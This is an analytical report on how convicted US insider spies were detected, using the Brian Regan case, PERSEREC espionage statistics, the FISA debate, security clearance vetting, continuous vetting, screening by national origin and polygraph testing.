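# How Convicted Insider Spies Were Detected

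## The stages between a first suspicion and a conviction

An insider spy gives a foreign government protected information that their employer gave them access to. Locks and passwords do little to stop such a person, so governments check people before trusting them with secrets, record what they do with files, and try to recruit sources inside foreign intelligence services who can report that a secret has arrived there.

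An *insider* is a person who misuses access that an employer gave them. A *spy* is an insider who passes, or tries to pass, protected information to a foreign government, while a *leaker* passes it to the press or the public. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, makes much the same distinction. It calls spying "classic espionage" and treats leaks as a separate type, though prosecutors charge both under a group of statutes whose core dates from 1917. Spying is much harder to detect, because a foreign service hides what it has received, whereas an employer can learn of a leak once a newspaper prints it. The *time undetected*, from the first act of spying to its discovery, can run to years.

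Most of the people concerned hold a *security clearance*, which a government grants after a background investigation and which allows them to see classified information. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do. In the American system, "Secret" covers information whose release could cause serious damage to national security, and "Top Secret" covers information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some material is also classed as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate permission to see.

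Several US agencies share the work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most background investigations, though some intelligence agencies do their own. The employing agency generally decides whether to grant the clearance, and its security office keeps the door records and computer logs. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates suspected espionage inside the country. The Department of Justice decides on charges, and a US Attorney, one of its regional prosecutors, takes the case to court.

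### First lead, attribution and proof

Saying that something "caught" a spy can mean that it provided the first lead, the attribution or the proof. The *first lead* is the information that first revealed to investigators that a spy or leaker existed, or pointed to one. *Attribution* is identifying the person responsible for a known loss of secrets. *Proof* is the evidence or confession that supported the conviction. Sometimes one event provides all three, as when a man offers documents to an undercover agent who is filming him, but often they come months apart and from different sources.

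Keeping these stages separate helps anyone deciding where to spend a security budget. A newspaper or press release may credit computer logs with catching a spy without making clear whether the logs raised the alarm or were used later in the investigation. If the logs raised the alarm, an employer with good logs can hope to catch a spy the same way. But if an informant had already revealed the theft, and investigators then used the logs to find out who had opened the stolen files, no one would have read the logs without the informant.

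The public hears far more about proof than about the earlier stages of a case. Prosecutors have to present proof to a jury, or at least in the papers that accompany a guilty plea, but they do not have to tell a jury how the FBI first became interested in the defendant. There are strong reasons to keep that secret, since a foreign government that learns of an informant in its consulate can arrest him, and one that learns the Americans are reading its messages can change its codes.

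The defendant's right to a fair trial can conflict with the need to protect secrets. Defence lawyers may need classified material to answer the charges, or may demand it in the hope that the government will drop the case rather than hand it over, a tactic known as graymail. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* traces the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 mainly to this conflict. The Act lets a judge decide before trial which secrets can be used in court, but prosecutors may still struggle to make their case. Thomas Drake, a former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), faced charges of illegally keeping classified documents. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge rejected some of the substitutes that prosecutors had offered for secret evidence, and they planned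 to cut every reference to the technology in question. Drake eventually pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour concerning his use of a computer.

Governments can also avoid the problem by not prosecuting or by offering a deal. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Has No Proof Spy Letters Sent*, a report from one spy trial, says such trials are rare because the government would rather make a deal than risk exposing secrets in open court. A court file that names no informant is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

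### The case of Brian Regan

That rare trial was of Brian Regan, an Air Force master sergeant who began working in 1995 at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites. He retired from the Air Force in August 2000 and returned to the NRO the next summer as an employee of a contractor, TRW. According to his indictment (U.S. District Court, 2002), by January 1999 he was using Intelink, the intelligence agencies' classified version of the internet, to look up military information on Iran, Iraq, Libya and China that had nothing to do with his job. One of his search terms was "Lybia top secret".

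The first lead came in the autumn of 2000. *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit that the FBI's lead agent, Steven Carr, swore in August 2001, attributes it only to "reliable source information" that someone had given an unnamed "Country A" a set of US documents, most of them classified, along with encrypted messages offering more. According to the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, who wrote a book about the case, a confidential informant at the Libyan consulate gave the FBI's New York office three envelopes that an unknown sender had posted separately (Bhattacharjee, 2019). One held a coded letter, another the decoding instructions and the third the code sheets. The sender had split them up so that a single intercepted envelope would be useless, but had not anticipated that someone at the receiving end would collect all three.

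Regan had thought about informants, though. In a nearly identical letter he drafted to Saddam Hussein, quoted in the indictment, he explained that he would stay anonymous because most spies are caught when a defector brings their names to the West. The precaution partly worked, because the informant could give the FBI the package but not a name. *How Misspellings Caught A Spy* (Martin, 2016), a radio interview with Bhattacharjee, describes the informant as not knowing who the sender was.

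Investigators therefore had to start with the papers to identify their author. According to Bhattacharjee, Carr received them on 4 December 2000 and began by listing what they revealed about the writer. The writer claimed a Top Secret clearance, which still left tens of thousands of candidates. His system of abbreviations suggested military training, and he spelled terribly. He had also supplied an email address for replies, and the provider's records showed that someone had opened the account from public libraries in the Maryland suburbs of Washington. Carr marked the libraries on a map, saw that they clustered near the NSA, and guessed that the sender worked there. He was wrong about the agency, but Regan did live near those libraries, in the town of Bowie.

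What tied the package to Regan in the affidavit was mostly office records:

- The computer in his old NRO office held the Intelink addresses of several of the documents in the package, visited by someone using his password. Server records linked the same machine to three more.
- The package contained a CIA report printed on a known date. Intelink's audit records showed someone opening that report from Regan's office computer at 8:52 that evening. His badge had opened the office suite at 1:55 in the afternoon, and his passcode set its alarm at 1:15 the next morning.
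- Another document came from a course in Colorado in 1997. Only two people from the NRO had attended, and Regan was the one designated to receive its classified handouts.
- A copy of an intelligence manual whose table of contents was in the package stood on a shelf behind his former desk, with his name on it.

The affidavit has one sentence on the misspellings that gave *The Spy Who Couldn't Spell* its title, noting that the same errors appeared in the messages and in documents typed on Regan's computer. In the interview, Bhattacharjee says only that the misspellings were one of the clues that let the FBI narrow its list of suspects. The two accounts are compatible, because an affidavit has to show a magistrate probable cause and need not follow the order in which agents found things. The affidavit does show that agents were searching Regan's old office in April 2001, so they had his name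 within about four months of the package reaching Carr's desk.

Gathering proof took until late August. The FBI began following Regan in June and watched him look up foreign embassies on a library computer, which he left without logging off. He flew to Germany at the end of June and came back a week later. Carr's team could also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 1978 law that governs secret searches and wiretaps in intelligence cases. According to the affidavit, the acting Attorney General had to approve the use of the results in a criminal case. On 25 July, Regan regained the access to compartmented information that he had lost when he retired. The affidavit says he needed it for his work for the NRO as a TRW contractor. Investigators may also have wanted to see what he would do with the access, but that is conjecture.

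Regan went back to Intelink within days. On 23 August a hidden camera in his office showed him reading a Secret document and writing in a small notebook. He had told colleagues he was about to take his family to Disney World, but he held a ticket to Zurich for that afternoon. FBI agents stopped him at Dulles airport. According to the indictment, the notebook and a slip in his wallet contained strings of innocent-looking words that encoded the coordinates of missile sites in Iraq and China, taken from images he had viewed at work. A paper hidden in his right shoe listed Iraqi and Chinese diplomatic addresses in Europe. Regan denied knowing anything about codes, but when the agents showed him photographs of the code tables from his bag, he told them, "This is my stuff."

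At the trial in early 2003 the prosecution relied heavily on things Regan had kept or carried. The Los Angeles Times' *Accused Veteran Said to Be 'Playing Spy'* described letters on his personal computer as part of the main evidence and noted that the government did not allege that he had passed any secrets. Lawyers showed exhibits to the jury on screens that spectators could not see. Carr testified, the Los Angeles Times reported, that the government had no evidence that Regan sent his letters to the Iraqi and Libyan leaders. In February the jury convicted him of attempted espionage for Iraq and for China and of gathering national defence information. It acquitted him on the count concerning Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regan Guilty of Trying to Spy for Iraq, China*. On 20 March the judge approved a sentence of life in prison without parole, which the two sides had negotiated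 (The Washington Times, 2003).

Carr's testimony is hard to reconcile with his own affidavit, in which he said a package had reached "Country A", and harder still with Bhattacharjee's account of three envelopes. No public record resolves the conflict. The newspaper may have compressed what Carr told the court, or he may have been speaking only of the drafts on Regan's laptop. Prosecutors may also have chosen not to use the envelopes because they would have had to explain how the FBI got them. That would also explain why the Libya count was the one that failed.

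Details of the first lead became public slowly. Within two months of the arrest, an unnamed source told the Associated Press that the country was Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Analyst Charged in Spying Case* (2001). At the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), reporters asked twice whether Regan had sent the letters, and the Deputy Attorney General would not go beyond the indictment. Bhattacharjee's book brought the informant's role to a general audience in 2016, about sixteen years after the event, and the detail about the consulate still depends on his reporting. Someone who read only the trial coverage would have concluded that the FBI caught Regan by watching him at libraries and searching him at an airport.

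The evidence against Regan also did not show how much he had stolen. He had only a fraction of the material with him at the airport. *Statement on case by U.S. Attorney Paul McNulty*, from July 2003, reports that investigators had dug up more than 20,000 pages of classified documents, along with CD-ROMs and videotapes, from 19 holes in state parks in Virginia and Maryland.

### What an employer can do alone

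The NRO could have gathered much of the evidence identifying Regan without the FBI, because it controlled the computers and doors and kept the training records. A credit check might have revealed his debts, which were $53,000 in February 2001, according to the affidavit. But the NRO could not have placed an informant in a Libyan consulate, compelled an email provider to give access to an account, or searched a suitcase at an airport.

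Detection methods in general divide the same way. Within the limits of employment law, an organisation can vet its staff and in some cases give them polygraph tests. It can also take reports from coworkers and families, ask about unexplained money, and study its access logs, which record who opened, searched, copied or printed a file, and when. Undercover stings, informants in foreign services and the decryption of foreign messages require a state's legal powers and intelligence agencies. In Regan's case, the state supplied the first lead. Government systems had been recording his searches for Iraqi and Libyan secrets since at least January 1999, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone questioned the searches before the envelopes arrived.

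## What collections of espionage cases show about detection

Brian Regan's case shows how far apart the first lead and the proof can be, but one case cannot show how often informants, coworkers or computer logs provide the first lead. Measuring that takes many cases recorded in the same way. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) had been collecting cases for about 30 years when it published its fourth report in 2017. The US Defense Department set up the centre in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for almost two decades. A commission on security practices had complained that it had little research to work from.

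### How PERSEREC built its database

PERSEREC's researchers worked mainly from public sources, including newspaper and magazine articles, biographies of spies, and case summaries compiled by others. They looked up some missing facts in the classified files of several agencies, but kept the database almost entirely unclassified so that they could publish from it. Coders reduced each case to a set of variables, such as age, rank, clearance, motive, and the dates on which the spying began and ended. The database is for official use only, so outsiders have to rely on the published reports.

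The first report, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covers 117 people from an initial list of more than 150. It excludes people who kept classified papers but showed no sign of intending to pass them on. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people. A 2008 edition covers 173, and Herbig's 2017 study covers 209.

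Only 114 of the 150 people in the 2002 report were convicted of spying, counting attempts and conspiracies. Four killed themselves before their trial or sentencing was over. Another 14 were never prosecuted because, for example, they had defected, died, been given immunity or been allowed to retire. The remaining 18 were charged with espionage but prosecuted for another offence.

The rising total is also a poor guide to how much spying went on. Herbig and Wiskoff moved the wartime cases, including the atomic spies, into a separate database. They write that they added 33 cases to the original 117, but that would give their total of 150 only if they had removed none, so they must have added more than 33. Later editions added some people who had spied decades earlier but whose spying had only just become known.

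The definition of a spy widened as well. By 2017 the database included leakers, unregistered agents of foreign governments, people who broke export controls and people who stole trade secrets. What Herbig calls classic espionage made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s but only 78% of those that began later. In the later group, 44% held no current security clearance. One of them, Marc Knapp, had been out of work for more than two years when he began negotiating to sell restricted military equipment, including a fighter jet, to a man he believed was buying for Iran. He pleaded guilty and counts as one of the 209, although he had no employer who could have caught him.

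### How long the spying lasted

Herbig sorts the 209 people by when they began spying and then by how long they continued. PERSEREC uses "intercepted" for those the authorities stopped before they passed anything.

| Began spying | People | Volunteered | Intercepted | Spied for under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51% | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
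| 1980–1989 | 74 | 64% | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 59% | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

The share who spied for five years or more halved between the first group and the last, which Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage. Some of that fall occurs because the data stop in 2015. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by then, and anyone still undiscovered is missing from the table.

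The share of spies known to have been intercepted can fall considerably as more cases come to light. In 1992, Wood and Wiskoff knew of 48 people who had begun spying since 1980, and the authorities had intercepted 28 of them (58%). By 2017, the 1980s group had grown to 74, but only 29 had been intercepted (39%). Nearly all the spies added in those 25 years had managed to pass something. The 28% for the newest group may well fall in the same way as cases that took longer to detect come to light.

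The table also understates how long spies went undetected, because it measures how long they spied, and some stopped long before they were found. Herbig describes the people in the under-a-year column as quickly caught, but the column shows only that they spied for less than a year. Thomas Dolce, a civilian analyst at an Army proving ground in Maryland, supplied documents to South Africa between 1979 and 1983, according to Wood and Wiskoff, and was sentenced in 1989. By the table's measure he spied for about four years, though he was sentenced a decade after he began. The appendix to the 2002 report lists when each person began spying and when they were arrested, so readers could use it to estimate the time undetected more closely.

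### How the spies came to notice

A record of how investigators first learned of each spy would be the most useful data for a detection programme, but PERSEREC has not published it in its 1992, 2002 or 2017 reports. Wood and Wiskoff's 1992 report lists 56 variables, including city of birth and arresting agency, but none on how the spy was discovered. The tables in the two later reports cover motives, clearances, recipients, payments and sentences, but not discovery.

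Herbig writes that the researchers collected details on "how people were caught" where they could find them, and warns that open sources are often deliberately vague about counterintelligence. The details may have been too patchy or too sensitive to tabulate.

One older study did record discovery case by case. In 1988 Jepson, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, charted 54 people connected with the Defense Department, and Herbig and Wiskoff list "how the person was discovered" among the chart's headings. They summarize his findings about money, schooling, marriage and foreign ties, but not about discovery. His cases end in December 1987, so even a full count of how these people were discovered would leave out Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who were arrested in 1994 and 2001.

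An official American training text attributes about half of the arrests of Americans who held clearances to sources inside the foreign intelligence service. If that is right, all other means of detection, including coworkers' reports, access logs and undercover stings, account for the other half. None of the three PERSEREC reports contains a table that could confirm the figure.

Two other figures in the same text suggest where it came from. According to the text, 26% of spies were arrested before they had done any damage, and 47% were caught in the first year. If these groups were separate, 73% of spies would have been caught within a year, a share far higher than in any PERSEREC report. In the 2002 report, 26% were intercepted and another 20% spied for less than a year, for a total of 46%. In the 1992 report, the two groups totaled 47%. The training text's 47% therefore almost certainly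 includes its 26%, and both figures probably come from some version of PERSEREC's data.

This makes the "about half" figure a little more credible, since PERSEREC's researchers had at least gathered notes on how people were caught, but it could equally be an experienced officer's estimate. If it is accurate, and foreign sources played little part in the 26% of arrests that came before any damage, then they exposed about two-thirds of the other spies and matter even more for catching those who do damage. That assumption may be wrong, since an informant can also report an early offer, as one did with Regan. I would treat the figure as a sign that foreign sources are a major route to discovery, but would not use it to allocate a budget.

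### Did a surveillance law catch spies sooner?

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, tried to explain both why Americans spied and how they were caught. They used public sources to gather 40 variables on 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying. Their appendix prints seven of the variables, which don't include how each spy was discovered, so their explanation of detection rests largely on when spies were caught. Excluding defectors who got away, 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow credit much of this increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

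Before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), presidents and attorneys general approved wiretaps in national security cases without a warrant. Courts often threw out the resulting evidence, and the FBI became reluctant to use it. If the government applied to an ordinary court for a warrant, it might have to reveal in public that it had lost a secret and how it knew, which would also confirm to the foreign buyer that the secret was genuine. FISA sent these applications to a special court of seven federal judges who heard them in secret. Taylor and Snow report that attorneys general approved an average of 177 warrantless surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved an average of 530 surveillances a year between 1980 and 1994.

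Their article contains some errors. It gives the number of cases as 129 at one point, dates the start of Ames's spying to 1991 in the text but to about 1984 in the appendix, and calls 1984 the "Year of the Spy", a label that Herbig attaches to 1985. These errors do not undermine the argument. The lack of case numbers behind the 23% and the 38% is a bigger problem, because it makes the comparison hard to check.

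The argument is strongest on proof, because FISA gave prosecutors wiretap evidence that courts would accept, which must have made some cases possible. It is less clear that the law produced more first leads, because the government could already listen in on foreign missions before 1978. The FISA court's orders also cover foreign intelligence in general. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that such surveillance may or may not turn up an American spy, so a threefold rise in approvals need not mean an equal rise in spy-hunting.

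The timing also raises doubts about FISA's role. Taylor and Snow accept that the Carter administration's decision to prosecute spies more vigorously played a part, but argue that this policy could not have worked without FISA. Yet the policy was already under way before FISA was passed. Christopher Boyce, who stole documents from a vault at the defence contractor TRW, went on trial in 1977, and the judge held closed hearings to protect the secrets involved. Early in 1978 the FBI arrested Ronald Humphrey of the US Information Agency after filming him at work with a hidden television camera. Later figures also fit the theory poorly. Applications to the FISA court rose from 319 in 1980 to 1,012 in 2000, according to Herbig and Wiskoff, but the share of spies intercepted was lower among those who began after 1990 than among those who began in the 1980s.

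A rival explanation is that many spies of the 1980s were clumsy volunteers. Volunteers made up 63% of Wood and Wiskoff's 117 spies but 91% of those intercepted. The intercepted spies had a median age of 23, against 31 for those who succeeded, and most were in the military. Ten of the 13 spies in the lowest three enlisted grades failed at the first attempt, but none of the 11 senior sergeants, chief petty officers and warrant officers did. Herbig likewise attributes the high failure rate of the 1980s to young enlisted men trying to make some money.

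A larger number of volunteers cannot fully explain the rise in interceptions, though. Between the first two groups in the table, the volunteers' share rose only from 51% to 64%, while the share of all spies intercepted rose from 9% to 39%. If everyone intercepted was a volunteer, which is close to the truth, then 18% of volunteers in the first group were intercepted (6 of 34), against 62% in the second (29 of 47). On that assumption, a volunteer's chance of being stopped at the outset roughly tripled.

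The volunteers may have been intercepted because they were less competent spies, as their youth and low rank suggest, or because the FBI had improved. The Reagan administration claimed to have doubled the number of people working on counterespionage between 1981 and 1985. Wood and Wiskoff thought the two explanations equally likely.

Another possibility is that earlier failures never became public. Before the late 1970s, the intelligence agencies generally preferred to neutralise spies quietly. Under a secret agreement with the Justice Department, from 1954 until President Ford ended it in 1976, the CIA alone decided whether to refer employees suspected of crimes for investigation. Herbig and Wiskoff consider changes in prosecution policy the main reason spying appears to rise and fall over the decades. A clerk whom the Army quietly discharged in 1965 after he telephoned an embassy would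 have left little for newspapers to report or researchers to code. If the agencies were most willing to hush up cases in which nothing had been lost, the 23% for the years before 1978 is too low, and part of the later increase is due to greater publicity.

I think the volunteers and the change in prosecution policy explain more of the rise than FISA does, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. None of the three has much to do with what employers did. Early interception also rarely worked against spies recruited by a foreign service. Wood and Wiskoff counted 26 of them, and the authorities stopped only one before he had passed any information.

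## Security clearances and background checks

An employer's first chance to stop a spy is to refuse that person access to secrets. In the United States, people cannot apply for a clearance themselves, so an agency or contractor with a post to fill must start the process. The applicant completes a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, arrests and drug use, and signs releases that let investigators obtain private records. Agencies have used the same three forms for more than 30 years. They are now replacing them with a single questionnaire, but collected only about 300 copies of it between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

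Investigators compare the applicant's answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant, such as colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reports more than 2.6 million background investigations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, including those for posts with no access to secrets. Many people start work before investigators finish. The Performance Accountability Council estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of people being vetted do not have to wait for a final decision before starting.

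An adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, divided allegiance, the handling of protected information, money, alcohol, drugs, crime and honesty. A problem under one guideline does not by itself decide the outcome, because the adjudicator also considers how serious and how recent the conduct was, and whether the person has dealt with it. The intelligence director's office plans a full review of these guidelines, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the minutes of a committee in which agencies and contractors discuss security rules. A contractor's employee facing refusal receives a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing and then appeal.

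For decades agencies repeated the investigation every ten years for a Secret clearance and every five for Top Secret (Vergun, 2021, *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*), though backlogs sometimes caused delays. DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Agencies now rely on *continuous vetting*, automated record checks that run between or in place of reinvestigations, though contractors' employees still update their questionnaire every five years (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*).

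### What continuous vetting produces

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes checks of public and government records, supplemented by information from the person's own agency and by further investigation at set times or after certain events. When a check finds something, the system sends security staff an alert to review. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and reports later arrests. DCSA is still extending the service to contractors. It began with those whose prints the FBI had held since May 2018, according to NISPPAC (2026).

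DCSA was continuously vetting about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025. By the spring of 2026, 78% of people subject to vetting across government were enrolled. People in national security posts were already enrolled. Much of the gap was among staff in "public trust" posts, which carry no access to secrets, and only 54% of those staff were enrolled. The Performance Accountability Council nevertheless rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

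The number of alerts has varied widely. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony by a GAO director, reports about 30,000 alerts needing review per quarter in fiscal year 2023 and more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and found a peak of about 125,000 that summer, followed by a fall to about 50,000 in the autumn. The autumn figure is consistent with an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which gave a rate of 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, 4.18 million people would generate about 47,000 alerts. The council does not explain the fall. The number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026.

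None of these figures show what the alerts concern, so an outsider cannot tell how many involve unpaid debts and how many involve hidden contact with a foreign official. The council divides alerts only by whether someone had already reported the problem, and the Department of Homeland Security sorts its alerts by seriousness. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 92% as low risk and 2% as high risk. The department's total is about ten times the recent total for the whole government, so it presumably includes raw hits that other figures leave out.

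DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problem behaviour an average of three years sooner in high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, and seven years sooner in moderate-risk posts, which include those needing Secret. These gains look too large given the old schedule, which set reinvestigations every five years for the first group and every ten for the second. If problems are equally likely to start at any point in the cycle, reinvestigations would find them after an average of two and a half years and five years respectively, so even instant detection could save no more than that. Reinvestigations may have been running late, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate covers all problem behaviour, and the council does not say whether any alert has exposed a spy.

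### Why a clean record says little about later spying

The guidelines focus on people who are unreliable or open to pressure, and most of what investigators can check has already happened. Someone who has not yet thought of spying when the adjudicator reads the file has no such plans to hide. Brian Regan's first known searches for Iraqi and Libyan secrets came more than three years after he arrived at the National Reconnaissance Office. According to Herbig, Americans who began spying after 1990 were usually middle-aged, which is consistent with deciding to spy well into a career. Many of them held no current clearance, however, so vetting could hardly have reached them.

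Financial checks may reveal debts before the spying starts, but many honest people have debts too. Payments from a foreign service would be stronger evidence, but Herbig finds that 68% of the post-1990 group received nothing, so there was no secret income to find. Credit files reveal even less about divided loyalty.

Reinvestigations at least allowed investigators to look again at people who had changed since they were hired. The number of convicted spies first exposed by a routine reinvestigation is unknown. PERSEREC's published reports give no counts of spies by how they were discovered, so the lack of a figure does not mean there were none.

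The longer people spied, the more likely they were to come up for reinvestigation. Someone who spied for one year had roughly a one in five chance of coming up for a Top Secret reinvestigation, and one in ten for Secret. About 56 of Herbig's 209 people spied for five years or more. Any of them who held a Top Secret clearance throughout, at an agency that kept to a five-year schedule, would have faced at least one reinvestigation while spying. Aldrich Ames of the CIA went through one and kept his job. Some of the 56 had no clearance or only a Secret one, so the number of missed chances must be smaller than 56, but the five-year check still allowed long spying careers.

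Continuous vetting removes the long gaps between background checks without changing what is checked. Agencies will learn of an arrest within days instead of years, but the vetting provides no obvious way to detect that someone with a good credit score and no arrests has written to an embassy.

### The people vetting keeps out

Caught spies are a poor guide to the value of vetting because the people it excludes never reach the secrets. Others may not apply at all, knowing that investigators will ask about foreign payments or a criminal past. A foreign service that wants to place its own agent in an American agency has to find someone whose history will survive the check, and it may decide that recruiting an existing employee is easier. Because people must pass vetting to get a clearance, every spy who holds one will have passed, however many others vetting stopped, so convictions cannot be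 used to measure how well it works.

There is little evidence on refusals. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, told NISPPAC in March 2026 that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. He did not break down the other 2% by reason, and the figure does not show how many people employers chose not to put forward. DCSA made about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025. If 2% of them went against the applicant, that would be about 14,000 people, though the 722,800 may include decisions unrelated to clearances.

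Suppose that one in 1,000 of those people would have become a spy. Vetting would then be stopping about 14 a year, while Herbig's data include fewer than three a year who began spying between 1990 and 2015. On those numbers, exclusion would matter more than every method of detection combined. If the true rate were one in 100,000, vetting would stop one spy every seven years. Nobody has measured the rate, and doing so would be very hard because the people an agency refuses never get the chance to betray it.

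Researchers with access to classified files might get better evidence on the deterrent effect. Agencies enrolled different groups in continuous vetting at different times, so researchers could compare how long spies went undetected before and after enrolment. They would have to wait years for enough cases to come to light, and account for other changes in the meantime.

Mistaken refusals also do harm. Over a year the hearings office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons and rejected 90, or about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate. Alerts can hold people back even without a refusal. According to Jamison, contractors complained in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept cleared employees from moving to new programmes. Like the polygraph, continuous vetting flags far more people than could plausibly be spies. At the autumn 2025 rate it would generate about 190,000 new alerts a year.

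Vetting is still worthwhile because it screens out some people with an obvious reason to sell secrets. It also creates a file of finances, foreign contacts and past addresses that investigators can consult when they are trying to identify who passed on secrets. However, employers cannot rely on it to reveal that someone who already has access has begun to spy.

### Screening by national origin

Foreign ties are a legitimate subject for a background check. Herbig found that divided loyalties were a motive for 22% of the Americans who began spying from 1990 onwards, or about 15 of 67, which supports asking applicants about attachments to other countries. The finding doesn't justify treating birthplace as a warning sign, because it describes the motives of known offenders, not how many people with such attachments go on to spy. Birthplace also doesn't determine loyalty, since a native-born American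 can sympathise with a foreign government and an immigrant can detest the one he or she left.

The other, much larger set comes from *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), which identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born and 12 were of unknown origin. Nowrasteh puts the yearly chance that a foreign-born resident committed such a crime and was identified at about 1 in 2.2 million, roughly six times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for a native-born American. He directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, so the disparity weighs against his own policy views.

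His "spies", however, are a much broader group than the insiders in this report. He counts more than 20 times as many people as PERSEREC does for roughly the same period. The government was the victim in about 83% of the cases, and violations of the Arms Export Control Act made up more than 65.7% of those, or over half of the entire collection. China was the most common foreign birthplace, with 184 people, followed by Mexico with 172. Many of those born in Mexico sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminal organisations, and may never have had an employer's secrets to betray.

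The rates also use the wrong population for judging clearance applicants. Nowrasteh divides by all foreign-born and all native-born residents, but clearances normally require citizenship. The foreign-born people who hold them are therefore mostly naturalised Americans who have passed a background check, and their rate could be higher or lower than the one he gives. His figures also count only people the authorities found. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to find and prosecute Chinese espionage, and the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists with foreign ties, particularly those born in China. Closer scrutiny of one group will uncover more offenders in it even if its members offend no more often than anyone else.

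Birthplace is a poor test even if the numbers are taken at face value. At a rate of 1 in 2.2 million a year, excluding a million foreign-born people would prevent roughly one identified offence every two years and do nothing about the 39% of offenders who were born in the United States. Nowrasteh concludes that the danger justifies excluding individuals who pose a threat, but not banning travel and immigration from China. Suspicion based on origin can also misdirect an investigation, as critics say happened in the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born nuclear scientist whom prosecutors never charged with passing secrets to China. An adjudicator learns more by asking whether an applicant has relatives whom a foreign government could threaten, or has concealed a contact with one of its officials.

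## Polygraph examinations

A background check relies on records and on what other people have seen of a person. In a polygraph examination, an examiner tries to learn the rest by questioning the person while a machine records the body's responses. People with access to the most sensitive American secrets often have to take a polygraph every few years, and some agencies also test applicants before hiring them.

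### How examiners run and score a test

A polygraph records breathing through tubes around the chest, blood pressure and pulse through a cuff on the arm, and sweat through sensors on the fingers. None of these responses is specific to lying. Drawing on a 27-year CIA career and about a dozen tests of his own, O'Neill (2026) points out in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that people also sweat and tremble from fear, anger or frustration.

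Polygraph examiners compare a person's physical responses to different questions. They mix relevant questions, such as "Have you had unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service?", with control questions that would make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever betrayed a friend?" In theory, a truthful person reacts more strongly to the control questions and a liar to the relevant ones. In one common system, the examiner scores each bodily measure from −3 to +3 for each comparison, with negative numbers for a stronger reaction to the relevant question. The agency sets the thresholds at which the total counts as deceptive, truthful or inconclusive. Computer programs can make the same comparison and express the result as a probability of deception.

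Examinees can mask their reactions to the relevant questions by breathing deeply or tensing a muscle during the control questions, which exaggerates the reactions used for comparison. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US Department of Energy, found that some of these countermeasures apparently work in laboratories. Foreign intelligence services have the motive and resources to teach them.

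Police first used the polygraph to question suspects about a particular crime. According to *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017), the CIA wanted a broader test, and in late 1947 it hired Cleve Backster, a former Army interrogator, to design one. His test covered crime, drugs, homosexuality, communism, foreign contacts and the disclosure of secrets.

The change made the answers much harder to judge. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may trouble a scrupulous employee who once said too much over lunch. The National Research Council's committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions. Testing applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to predict spying from past conduct that may have little to do with it.

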